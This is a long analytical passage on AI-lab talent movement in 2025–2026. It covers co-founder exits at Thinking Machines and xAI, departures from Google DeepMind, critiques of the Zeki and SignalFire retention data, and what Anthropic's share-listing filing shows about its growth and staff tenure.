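But co-founders are a poor sample of a company's researchers. They are richer and better known than their colleagues, and the title is flexible. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a startup run by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver gave the title to six new hires. xAI also kept recruiting, hiring people from Meta in 2025 and two from the coding company Cursor in early 2026. In August 2026, five months after the last co-founder left xAI, JC Christian's ranking put its staff third hardest to poach. The ranking wasn't about researchers, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone followed the founders out.

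### Periodic Labs, Reflection AI and AMI Labs

Other startups took senior people from the large labs. Liam Fedus, a research vice president at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google DeepMind founded Periodic Labs, which applies AI to physics and chemistry. It launched in September 2025 with more than 20 researchers. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024, and it had about 60 people by October 2025. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, is newer. LeCun came from Meta, and the company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, came from the medical software company Nabla.

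Periodic and Reflection together had about 80 people, and their founders recruited from several companies. Even if all 80 had come from OpenAI, they would have been under 5% of its staff in September 2024. Startups like these can therefore take a lab's best-known researchers without visibly changing its attrition rate.

### Why people went back

Reporters have offered several reasons for the returns to OpenAI and the moves to Meta. Very few of these reasons come from the people who moved, though Weng's is the main exception.

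#### Money

Pay is the best supported of the general explanations, though the direct evidence comes from anonymous sources. One person who left Thinking Machines told Business Insider that some offers to founding members were worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and four sources called such offers a major cause of the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January exits "have more to do with money than otherwise".

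The sources who gave their names are outsiders. Sam Agre, a recruiter, said he sends staff at Thinking Machines messages with subject lines offering $1.5 million in cash "and up". The company advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for engineers, so his offers start at more than three times the top of that range. Agre earns his living by persuading people to move. His account still shows that even ordinary employees there could get much higher cash pay elsewhere, but it can't explain why Zoph or Metz left.

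Equity may explain the timing. Startup employees usually receive no shares until they have worked there for a year, a threshold called the one-year cliff, and then earn more each month. Three unnamed sources told Business Insider that many founding employees began reaching the one-year mark in early 2026. Dan Walter, a pay consultant, said such cliffs had become a weakness for startups during the AI boom.

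The departure dates mostly fit a one-year vesting cliff, if the co-founders' shares vested on the usual schedule. Murati had recruited the other co-founders by January 2025, so Zoph and Metz left after about a year. Tulloch left after about nine months, which would be before the cliff, and Weng stayed for well over a year. The cliff would explain why January was a convenient time to leave, but not why people wanted to leave.

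#### The risk of startup shares

Kahn and Goldman tentatively suggest, based on their own reasoning, that shares in a young lab may look riskier than shares in Google, Meta or a company close to a stock market listing, as OpenAI and Anthropic were. Axios reported in July 2026 that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible listing, but didn't name them.

If the co-founders left Thinking Machines for money, they probably did so partly because they doubted the value of its shares. Investors valued the startup at about $12 billion in July 2025, and by January 2026 it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gave a lower figure of at least $40 billion. An offer of $100 million equals 0.8% of the company at $12 billion, or 0.2% at $50 billion. A co-founder who expected to own more than that would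 give up paper wealth by accepting, which would make financial sense only if they doubted the valuation or badly wanted the money sooner. Nobody has published the co-founders' stakes, but 0.8% would be low for one of six founders.

Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that founders have less reason to stay because it has become easier to sell some of their shares early. Both this and the earlier explanation, that founders leave because their shares are too hard to turn into cash, are plausible in general. The column doesn't say whether anyone at Thinking Machines sold shares early, so it doesn't show which explanation applied there.

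#### Computing power

The suggestion that people left startups to get more computing power has the least evidence. Kahn and Goldman wrote that newer labs "may be having trouble" obtaining enough chips, but they cited nobody at Thinking Machines who said so. They also noted that startups have an advantage, because a lab without customers can devote most of its chips to research.

Evidence from the other two companies is mixed. Sutskever told SSI's staff and investors in July 2025 that "we have the compute", but he had just lost the co-founder responsible for obtaining it and had an incentive to sound confident. A year later, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported the company's statement that new money from Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. SSI may well have had enough for its work in 2025 and wanted far more later.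 xAI is the clearer counterexample. It had more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, one of the largest clusters in the world, and all eleven of its co-founders left anyway. Researchers may still care a great deal about computing power, as some told Axios, but having plenty of it was clearly not enough to keep xAI's co-founders.

#### Disputes, direction and health

Zoph and Murati had a real dispute, since even Simo said Murati fired him. The dispute doesn't explain why Metz and Schoenholz also left, though they may have wanted to keep working with Zoph, and both reported to him at OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman's unnamed source also mentioned frustration about the startup's product plans, but said the company had since dealt with it. The same source speculated that Simo hired the group partly to damage the startup's fundraising, but may not have been in a position to know Simo's motives.

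Musk said publicly in March 2026 that xAI was "not built right the first time around". The Next Web concluded that the company's problems were organisational, not financial, and reported tension over demands for better models around the time Ba left. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may also explain the timing of the departures. SpaceX bought the company with its own shares in February, a few months before SpaceX's stock market listing. Seven of the eleven left after that deal, when their stakes were about to become much easier to sell. Without statements from the founders, it's hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

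Weng wrote that she wanted work that was more predictable and "scoped". The Next Web saw some irony in her going from an exhausting job straight to one of the most contested problems in AI, but a research job at a large company is plausibly more predictable and scoped than helping to run a startup. Her explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about pay, and it is a reminder that some people leave startups because being a founder is hard, whatever their old employer offers.

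## Departures from Google DeepMind and the 2026 data

In SignalFire's 2025 figures, Google DeepMind retained staff almost as well as Anthropic. Between January and August 2026, DeepMind lost a Nobel laureate, a co-lead of its Gemini models and Google's chief scientist, and the data firm Zeki published figures that seemed to show a long decline. But Zeki also found that DeepMind was still hiring about twice as many researchers and engineers as it was losing. The new figures support the claim that Anthropic loses people more slowly than OpenAI, but they are much less informative about how fast DeepMind loses people.

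### Who left, and when

David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. He had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, and helped create AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016.

Silver's departure is hard to date precisely. DeepMind told staff in January 2026, but he had been on sabbatical for months and never came back. A Canadian entrepreneur, George Rose, had registered the new company in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*, and Silver became a director on 16 January. At the end of that month, his web page gave an Ineffable email address but still described him as leading a team at DeepMind, so anyone compiling data from it could have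 recorded him at either company.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a statement by Cooley, the law firm that advised the startup. Quartz (2026) reported that Google was among the investors.

Four of the six "cofounders" Ineffable added in September had worked at DeepMind: Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh. They may not all have come directly from DeepMind. Eleven days before Kahn reported the hires, Nolan described Czarnecki as chief technology officer of a different company, Fundamental.

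The next departures were to direct rivals. On Thursday 18 June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*). Shazeer had been back at Google for about two years. He had left to found the chatbot company Character.ai and returned in 2024, when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology (Kahn 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*).

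John Jumper said on the Friday that he was joining Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, Singh (2026) reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for their work on AlphaFold. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

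Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. Kahn attributed the drop to the two exits, but Fortune also reported that markets were falling worldwide at about that time, so the exits may explain only part of it.

OpenAI also lost Barret Zoph that week, for reasons that Axios called unexplained. It was his second departure from the company, after he had returned from Thinking Machines in January.

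On 5 August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google is a founding investor in the company and its cloud partner, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which reproduces messages to staff from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

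On the same day, Hassabis handed the running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The Week's *Google* (2026) covered this in an article about an exodus of talent, but Hassabis changed jobs within Alphabet, so he doesn't count as a departure.

| When, in 2026 | Who left | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| January | David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence |
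| 18 June | Noam Shazeer | OpenAI |
| 19 June | John Jumper | Anthropic |
| Soon afterwards | Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Discovery Loop |

Four of these nine people joined rival frontier labs, and the other five went to startups in which Google has invested. DeepMind still lost those five, but Google will share in the profits if the startups succeed. It also plans to keep working with Dean's company on machine learning infrastructure.

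### How garden leave delays the figures

Garden leave is a paid period after resignation during which the person may not start at a competitor. DeepMind reportedly put some researchers on garden leave for six to twelve months. A non-compete clause has a similar effect but applies after the job has ended, often without pay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, doesn't enforce most non-competes, so these restrictions matter more for DeepMind's staff in London.

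Britain may restrict non-competes. In February 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority supported banning them for people paid below a certain salary and limiting their length for everyone else (CMA (2026)). DeepMind's researchers presumably earn more than the threshold, so they could still face non-competes, but shorter ones. The proposal wouldn't necessarily affect garden leave.

Someone on garden leave may resign, stop being an employee and start a new job on dates months apart. Many people probably don't update their LinkedIn profile until they start the new job, so it still shows the old one long after they decided to leave.

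If a lab loses the same number of people every month, the delay does not change the yearly total, because late-appearing departures from the previous year replace the missing ones. When departures are rising, the delay makes the total too low. Suppose a lab that has long lost 10 people a month loses 20 a month in the last six months of a year in which it hires 360. It has lost 180 people that year, so it made two hires per departure. If every departure shows up six months late, the data will include only 120, and the lab will appear to have made three hires per departure.

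Garden leave can also raise the measured two-year retention rate. Someone who resigns after 20 months and then spends six months on garden leave still appears to be at the company on their second anniversary. SignalFire's rate for DeepMind was 78%. If everyone who left had served six months of garden leave, 78% would be the share who had not resigned within 18 months. At a constant rate of leaving, 72% would not have resigned within two years. With twelve months of garden leave, that figure would be 61%.

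Those are extreme cases, since only some staff had such terms. But DeepMind's 78% could be several points too high for this reason, or too low if SignalFire counted transfers to other Google teams as departures. This uncertainty is another reason to give little weight to the two-point gap between DeepMind and Anthropic.

### What Zeki counted

Zeki's analysis, which Nolan published in August 2026, covers 20,900 people at ten companies. It counts scientists in research or applied roles, engineers who work on research, machine learning or deep learning, and anyone whose title is "member of technical staff". Zeki left out interns, managers, executives, and people in non-technical or customer-facing jobs.

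This matches "researchers" better than anything SignalFire published. It covers a job title that SignalFire may have missed, and interns can't inflate its counts of hires and departures.

Zeki's data may leave out some of the best-known people. Jumper was a vice president and Dean was a chief scientist, so Zeki may have classed both as executives and excluded them. It is also unclear how Zeki counts researchers who become managers. If it records them as departures, the data would overstate losses at older labs, where more people have been around long enough to get promoted.

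Zeki has the same problem with out-of-date profiles as SignalFire, and the same interest in publicity. It gave these results exclusively to Fortune.

### Does Anthropic's lead survive the growth correction?

Yes, though it gets smaller. Zeki's ratios of hires to departures for 2025 were 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI. It also estimated that their research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% and 97% a year since 2022. Dividing growth by the ratio minus one gives departures as a share of the staff at the start of the year:

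- Anthropic: 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7%.
- OpenAI: 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21%.

Anthropic's raw ratio is about four times OpenAI's, but OpenAI's departure rate is only about three times Anthropic's. Measured against average headcount, both rates would be lower, at about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI.

The main weakness of this calculation is that the ratios cover 2025 while the growth rates are averages over several years. This probably doesn't matter much for Anthropic. Its total staff grew 145%, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 2,300 in late 2025, and using that growth rate also gives a departure rate of about 7%.

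OpenAI's rate is less certain. The company more than doubled in 2023, which raises its average growth rate, and it may well have grown more slowly in 2025. If its research staff grew by 50% that year, the departure rate would be 11%. OpenAI would match Anthropic only if growth were as low as 34%. So Anthropic's lead is probably real, but "three times" could easily be too high.

Out-of-date profiles could also hide departures. If they hid half of Anthropic's, its true departure rate would be about 14%. That is still below OpenAI's 21%, which would presumably be too low for the same reason.

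These rates are fairly close to the yearly losses that SignalFire's two-year retention figures imply, about 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two analyses covered different years and different staff, but less so because both relied on public profiles.

Zeki gave Meta a ratio of 3 for 2025, but Nolan reported no growth rate for the company. If its research staff grew at 23% a year, the sector average Zeki found, Meta would have lost about 12% of its starting staff. It would then look better than OpenAI, despite its lower ratio.

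### DeepMind's fall from twelve to two

By Zeki's count, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left. This drop is hard to interpret.

Slower hiring alone can make a ratio fall this far, without anyone becoming more likely to leave. If DeepMind lost staff at 9% a year throughout, a ratio of 12 would mean that it was growing by 99% a year, and a ratio of 2 would mean that it was growing by 9%.

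The 99% growth, surprisingly fast for a lab founded in 2010, may reflect Google's merger of Google Brain, its other large AI research group, into DeepMind. Google announced the merger in April 2023, the first month of the quarter that Zeki used as its baseline.

If Brain's researchers changed the employer on their profiles from "Google" to "Google DeepMind", each could have looked like a new hire. Suppose DeepMind actually hired 75 people that quarter and lost 25, a ratio of hires to departures of 3. If 225 Brain researchers also updated their profiles, the apparent ratio would rise to 12. Brain employed enough people to make this plausible.

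Zeki may instead have treated the two groups as one lab from the start, in which case the merger would have no effect. The ratios for the quarters before and after the merger would help settle this. If the ratio was about 12 in early 2023 and again in early 2024, the merger isn't the explanation. If it jumped for a quarter or two and then dropped back, the baseline is inflated. I think some inflation is more likely than not, given the timing.

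The merger could also distort DeepMind's growth rate, so it is very hard to work out how fast the lab loses people. Zeki put DeepMind's growth at 27% a year since 2022. Combined with a ratio of 2, that implies annual departures equal to 27% of starting staff, which would be a higher rate than OpenAI's. But the ratio is approximate, and the departure rate would be 18% if the ratio was 2.5 and 54% if it was 1.5.

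A company that grows 27% a year for four years becomes 2.6 times as large. If the merger doubled DeepMind's size, the remaining growth was only about 7% a year, and the departure rate would also be about 7%. So the data are compatible with DeepMind losing people as slowly as Anthropic or much faster than OpenAI.

The comparison with other labs is also uneven. DeepMind's 2-to-1 ratio covers a single quarter of 2026, which wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data in August, while the other labs' ratios cover all of 2025. Hiring varies from month to month, so a few weeks of slow recruitment could lower a quarterly ratio.

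The size of the fall is unreliable, but DeepMind was still clearly attracting people much more slowly than its younger rivals in 2026. Its ratio of 2 was low next to OpenAI's 5.7.

### Where people went, and who was hiring in Europe

According to Zeki, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere.

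Meta's share is surprisingly large, given that the 2026 headlines were mostly about Anthropic and OpenAI. Garden leave may partly explain this. A researcher who accepted an offer from Meta in summer 2025 and then had to wait six to twelve months would appear in these figures as a departure in the first half of 2026.

The percentages cover only departures from DeepMind, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio of moves in each direction. When Jumper left, The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported that engineers were leaving for Anthropic "at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1", citing industry analyses. This appears to be SignalFire's figure from May 2025, which doesn't cover 2026.

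Zeki's regional figures measure hiring, not retention. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. This was the sharpest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI lab in any region, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI benefited most.

Part of that fall reflects the arrival of competitors. Even with constant hiring, DeepMind's share would have dropped to 18.6% if total hiring in the region had grown to 2.6 times its earlier level. At Zeki's sector-wide growth rate of 23% a year, total hiring would be about 1.9 times as large after three years. If the region grew at that rate, DeepMind's own hiring there fell by roughly 30%, a substantial decline but much less than the 62% fall in its share.

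### The "net loss" in language models

Zeki also compared the expertise of people who joined and left DeepMind over the past 12 months. It found that 19.2% of leavers specialised in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of joiners. Zeki reported this as a net loss of expertise in these areas.

Two people join DeepMind for every one who leaves. For every 100 leavers, about 19 are specialists in these areas, compared with about 31 of the 200 joiners, a net gain of 12 specialists. The number of specialists would fall only if the ratio of joiners to leavers dropped below 1.23 (19.2 ÷ 15.6).

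Specialists' share of the staff may have fallen. In this example, DeepMind grows by 100 people, 12 of them specialists. If more than 12% of its existing staff work on these systems, which seems likely for a lab whose main product is Gemini, the share falls slightly.

Zeki's comparison also doesn't account for seniority, so losing Shazeer and hiring a new graduate would leave the count unchanged. And it leaves out people who change fields inside the company, which many of DeepMind's AlphaFold researchers did.

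### The AlphaFold authors

Two published counts of the AlphaFold authors who have left differ. Zeki's count for the AlphaFold2 paper is 13 of 29, or 45%. In July, the Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter of the original AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had gone, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. A quarter of 29 would be about seven people.

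The counts probably differ because they use different lists. The Financial Times included only full-time staff and looked at more than one paper. It also seems to have treated people who moved to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, as transfers. If Zeki counted them as departures, about six such people would explain the gap, but this is a guess. Either treatment is reasonable, because those researchers left the lab but still work for its parent company.

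The team has mostly broken up, whether or not its members stayed at DeepMind. DeepMind confirmed that it had moved most of the authors to other work over the previous year, including Gemini, enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Jumper and Adler had joined Code Strike, an internal group trying to improve Google's coding models, before they left for Anthropic.

### Twenty-two against 2.68

Zeki and SignalFire both published ratios of hires to departures that cover at least part of 2025. They put the labs in the same order but disagree widely about the numbers:

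| Lab | SignalFire, year to about mid-2025 | Zeki, 2025 | Zeki ÷ SignalFire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 | 1.4 |

The two firms' identical ranking of the three labs is weak evidence about retention. Two random rankings of three labs would match one time in six, and a lab's fast growth raises its ratio in both firms' data.

The disagreement between the two datasets is small for Meta and largest for Anthropic, as one would expect if SignalFire missed many people hired as members of technical staff, a title that is common at Anthropic but not at Meta. This pattern isn't proof, because the datasets also cover different jobs and only partly overlapping periods.

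Zeki's figure for Anthropic is much more plausible than SignalFire's. If Anthropic grew 152% in a year, SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost 90% of the engineers it had at the start of that year. Even if Zeki missed half of Anthropic's departures, the correct ratio would be about 11, four times SignalFire's.

### Why people left

Few of those who left have said why. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had given a public reason when Kahn wrote about them in June. Most of the explanations come from a few anonymous current and former employees. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), and to three current and two former employees for her article on Zeki's data. The two groups may overlap.

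#### Research and products

One complaint is that DeepMind stopped being a research lab. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected to do research and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

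Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline in DeepMind's ratio coincided with the tighter rules. The timing is weak evidence at best that the rules caused the decline, because slower hiring, the merger and rivals' offers could all have lowered the ratio over the same period. The leavers' destinations don't fit that explanation especially well either, since six in ten went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also build commercial products. Restrictions on research seem a better explanation for the people who left to found startups.

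Jumper is a possible exception. Google had moved him from science to coding, and Anthropic's chief executive had said the company planned to do more in biology. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, thought he wouldn't have left unless the scientific opportunity was better. This is speculation, but it fits the sequence of events.

Other employees made nearly the opposite complaint, that Google was too slow to turn research into products. Current and former staff described the lab to Kahn as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer left Google the first time because it was slow to release his chatbot. A large company can have both problems, but different people would leave over each.

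#### Pay

Employees also mentioned aggressive offers from rivals and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, according to one engineer who spoke to Nolan. Kahn reported that Google had also given some researchers stock options that vested faster than usual.

Alphabet is public, so its staff can sell their shares easily, but those shares are unlikely to multiply in value as a startup's might. This probably matters most to researchers who aren't yet rich. Kahn doubted that money was the main motive for Shazeer, who reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.ai deal.

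A Google spokesperson told Nolan that talent regularly moved between technology companies and that Google was focused on attracting people who shared DeepMind's mission. Google did not respond to her questions about Zeki's findings.

#### Workload and morale

By summer 2026, Google's models had fallen behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, particularly at coding, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that people were burning out. Google insiders told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the delays. If so, low morale and the delays made each other worse, and it is hard to say which came first.

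Some staff blamed Hassabis, who they said was rarely seen by the people working on Gemini. Google disputed this, saying he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

#### Military work

Alex Turner's resignation in June is the clearest case of someone leaving for a stated reason. Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, cited Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal, and a group of DeepMind's London staff began a union campaign in May.

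The deal might have pushed some people towards Anthropic, which had refused to drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The deal can't explain moves to OpenAI, which signed a similar agreement. People who sign a letter also don't necessarily resign, as OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023, and Turner is the only person Nolan named who left over the issue.

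## Anthropic's stock market filing and the explanations for its retention

Every retention figure for Anthropic so far came from outsiders reading public profiles. In October 2026 the company published its own staff data in the registration statement that US law requires before a company can sell shares to the public. The data show clearly how fast Anthropic has grown, but they are much less useful for working out how many people leave or why the others stay.

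### What Anthropic disclosed about its staff

Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or 169% a year. That is a little faster than the 152% Zeki estimated for its research and engineering staff. Press figures had lagged well behind. In late August, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put the workforce at "more than 2,500", less than half the number Anthropic reported for a date five weeks later.

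Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Hale (2026) expressed this as a monthly cost per person in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, but the average was probably well above that figure. If headcount grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 3,300 over those six months, which gives roughly $160,000 per person per month, or $1.9 million a year.

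Stock-based pay made up at least 60% of that total, since it rose by $1.9 billion over the year. Anthropic can afford this because staff costs fell from about 46% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 19% a year later. But high pay alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic, since OpenAI's small UK arm had even higher staff costs per employee in 2025.

The staff data EconoTimes took from the filing include no attrition rate. Anthropic must have the records to calculate one, because *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's economists, tracked the same employees over time to see how AI tools changed their output. Its key findings cover hiring and productivity, including a falling share of junior technical jobs among the company's openings, but not departures. The best available estimate of Anthropic's losses is therefore still the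 7% a year implied by Zeki's figures.

Registration statements also list risks to the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz titled one section "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", a play on the OpenAI staff's 2023 slogan. Technology companies almost always warn investors that they depend on key employees, so such a warning is not a sign that people are leaving.

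#### The seven co-founders

The filing is more informative about the co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists all seven as initial members of the company that holds the founders' votes. Membership doesn't prove that they all still work at Anthropic, but it is good evidence that none of them has broken with it in more than five years. At 9% attrition a year, about four of seven people would remain after five years, and the chance of all seven remaining would be about 4%. OpenAI has kept two or three of its eleven co-founders, and xAI has kept none.

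However, these seven people have reasons to stay that ordinary researchers don't. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that control will pass to the trust once enough of them leave.

#### Comparable data for OpenAI

OpenAI filed for its own listing on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's first filing, according to PitchBook (2026). Anthropic didn't publish its registration statement until October, so a June filing doesn't mean that staff data became public that month. The closest thing to comparable company data for OpenAI is its UK arm's accounts, which cover a tiny part of its workforce.

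#### How few people the 80% describes

SignalFire's 80% retention figure covers people hired when Anthropic had about 85 employees. Even a new calculation would leave out most of today's staff, because they haven't been there for two years. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year, according to Contrary Research. So at most 950 of its 5,300 employees, or 18%, could have been there for two years by September 2026.

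### Kedrosky's estimate of nine months

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that its median employee had worked there for about nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that he based this on the company's age and rapid growth.

Nine months sounds like a company that people can't wait to leave, but it is almost exactly what growth alone would produce. Suppose staff numbers multiply by g every year and nobody ever leaves. The number of people who have been there for at least t years is then the headcount t years ago, which is today's headcount divided by gᵗ. The median is the value of t at which this equals half of today's staff, so gᵗ = 2 and:

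median tenure = ln 2 ÷ ln g

Growth of 152% a year means g is 2.52, so the median is 0.693 ÷ 0.924 = 0.75 years, or nine months. Using the 169% growth in total headcount instead gives 8.4 months. The actual headcounts are consistent with this, since half of 5,300 is 2,650 and Anthropic had about 2,300 people in late 2025.

Departures shorten tenure, but not by much at this rate of growth. If a share a of the staff leaves each year, whatever their length of service, only (1 − a)ᵗ of the people who were there t years ago remain, and the formula becomes:

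median tenure = ln 2 ÷ (ln g − ln(1 − a))

| Staff leaving each year | Median tenure at 152% growth | Median tenure at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 months | 7.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 6.5 months | 1.5 years |

Kedrosky's figure for median tenure at Anthropic gives no information about how many people leave. It is a rough estimate derived from the company's growth. Median tenure is a useful guide to attrition at a company growing 10% a year, but at Anthropic it would differ by only two and a half months between losing nobody and losing 30% of staff a year.

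Kedrosky doesn't seem to have claimed otherwise. He argued that having so many recent hires could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven, and that early employees may have received their stock at much lower prices than newer ones. Both points are relevant to why people stay.

### Why people stay

There are three main explanations for Anthropic's retention, and they aren't mutually exclusive. Employees may stay because they believe in the company, because leaving would cost them a great deal of money, or because most of them joined recently.

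#### Mission and culture

SignalFire and Anthropic argued in a joint article in July 2025 that Anthropic's mission helps it retain staff. Every candidate takes the same culture interview, whatever the job. Nick Lewis, the Anthropic recruiter interviewed for the article, said the company was comfortable rejecting even very strong candidates who didn't care about its mission. He also said that leaders hold regular company-wide question sessions, write up failed experiments and take anonymous criticism.

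The interview could reduce departures by screening out people who would leave for a better offer, and the openness could do so by giving employees who disagree with a decision a way to act on it without resigning. Anthropic also planned to issue employees a special class of stock that has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is a rare first-hand account of the years that the 80% figure covers. Ivan Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI, but decided to join Anthropic after one of its co-founders talked to him over lunch about how to make AI go well. A recruiter then asked whether he'd like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. A company that recruits this way will probably attract people who are harder to lure away with money.

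Vendrov wrote from memory about a junior job and warned readers not to treat his account as a description of Anthropic as a whole. His account ends in May 2023. If he left then, SignalFire should have counted him among the employees Anthropic failed to keep for two years, and his case would show that a sense of mission can attract someone to a company without making them stay.

Selection is also harder at the company's current size. In 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring because "talent density beats talent mass", but its headcount has since grown more than fivefold. Employees who have completed training can assess candidates for cultural fit after only 30 days at the company. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture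 as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that so much money could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Fore cites an Axios report that interviewers now ask candidates how they'd feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question may not screen out many candidates who aren't committed to the mission, because the answer Anthropic wants is easy to guess and some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching.

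#### Shares that were rising and hard to sell

The second explanation, which Andrej Karpathy has endorsed, is that employees owned shares that kept rising in value but that they couldn't easily sell. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, according to Sacra. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion.

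A $1 million stock grant made in March 2025, vesting evenly over four years, would have been worth about $6 million by February 2026, ignoring dilution. An employee who left after one year would have given up three-quarters of it, or about $4.5 million. A rival would have had to offer at least that much to make up for the lost stock, and more if the employee expected the shares to keep rising. On this view, even employees who cared nothing for the mission would have stayed.

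The "hard to sell" half of the argument is weaker than the "rising" half. Sacra reports that in February 2026 Anthropic arranged for employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. The sale covered only about 1.6% of the company, but former employees could also take part. Stock discourages employees from leaving mainly because they lose whatever they haven't yet earned when they resign. They generally keep the stock they have earned, even if it is hard to sell.

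The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Most of the people counted in the 80% retention figure had reached their second anniversaries by early 2025, before the valuation rose most steeply. Anthropic's shares may well have been rising quickly before then, but so were OpenAI's, and OpenAI kept only 67% of its hires. DeepMind kept 78% even though its staff receive Alphabet shares, which they can sell on any trading day. Shares that rise and are hard to sell may help with retention, but a lab can apparently keep almost as large a share of its hires without them.

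#### A workforce too new to have left

The third explanation, which doesn't depend on employees' loyalty or wealth, is that many of them are new. About half of Anthropic's staff joined in the past nine months. People who have just changed jobs usually stay for a while, and under the usual vesting schedule, anyone who leaves within a year gets no shares. A company that doubles or triples in size every year always has many employees in their first year, so its attrition rate will look low.

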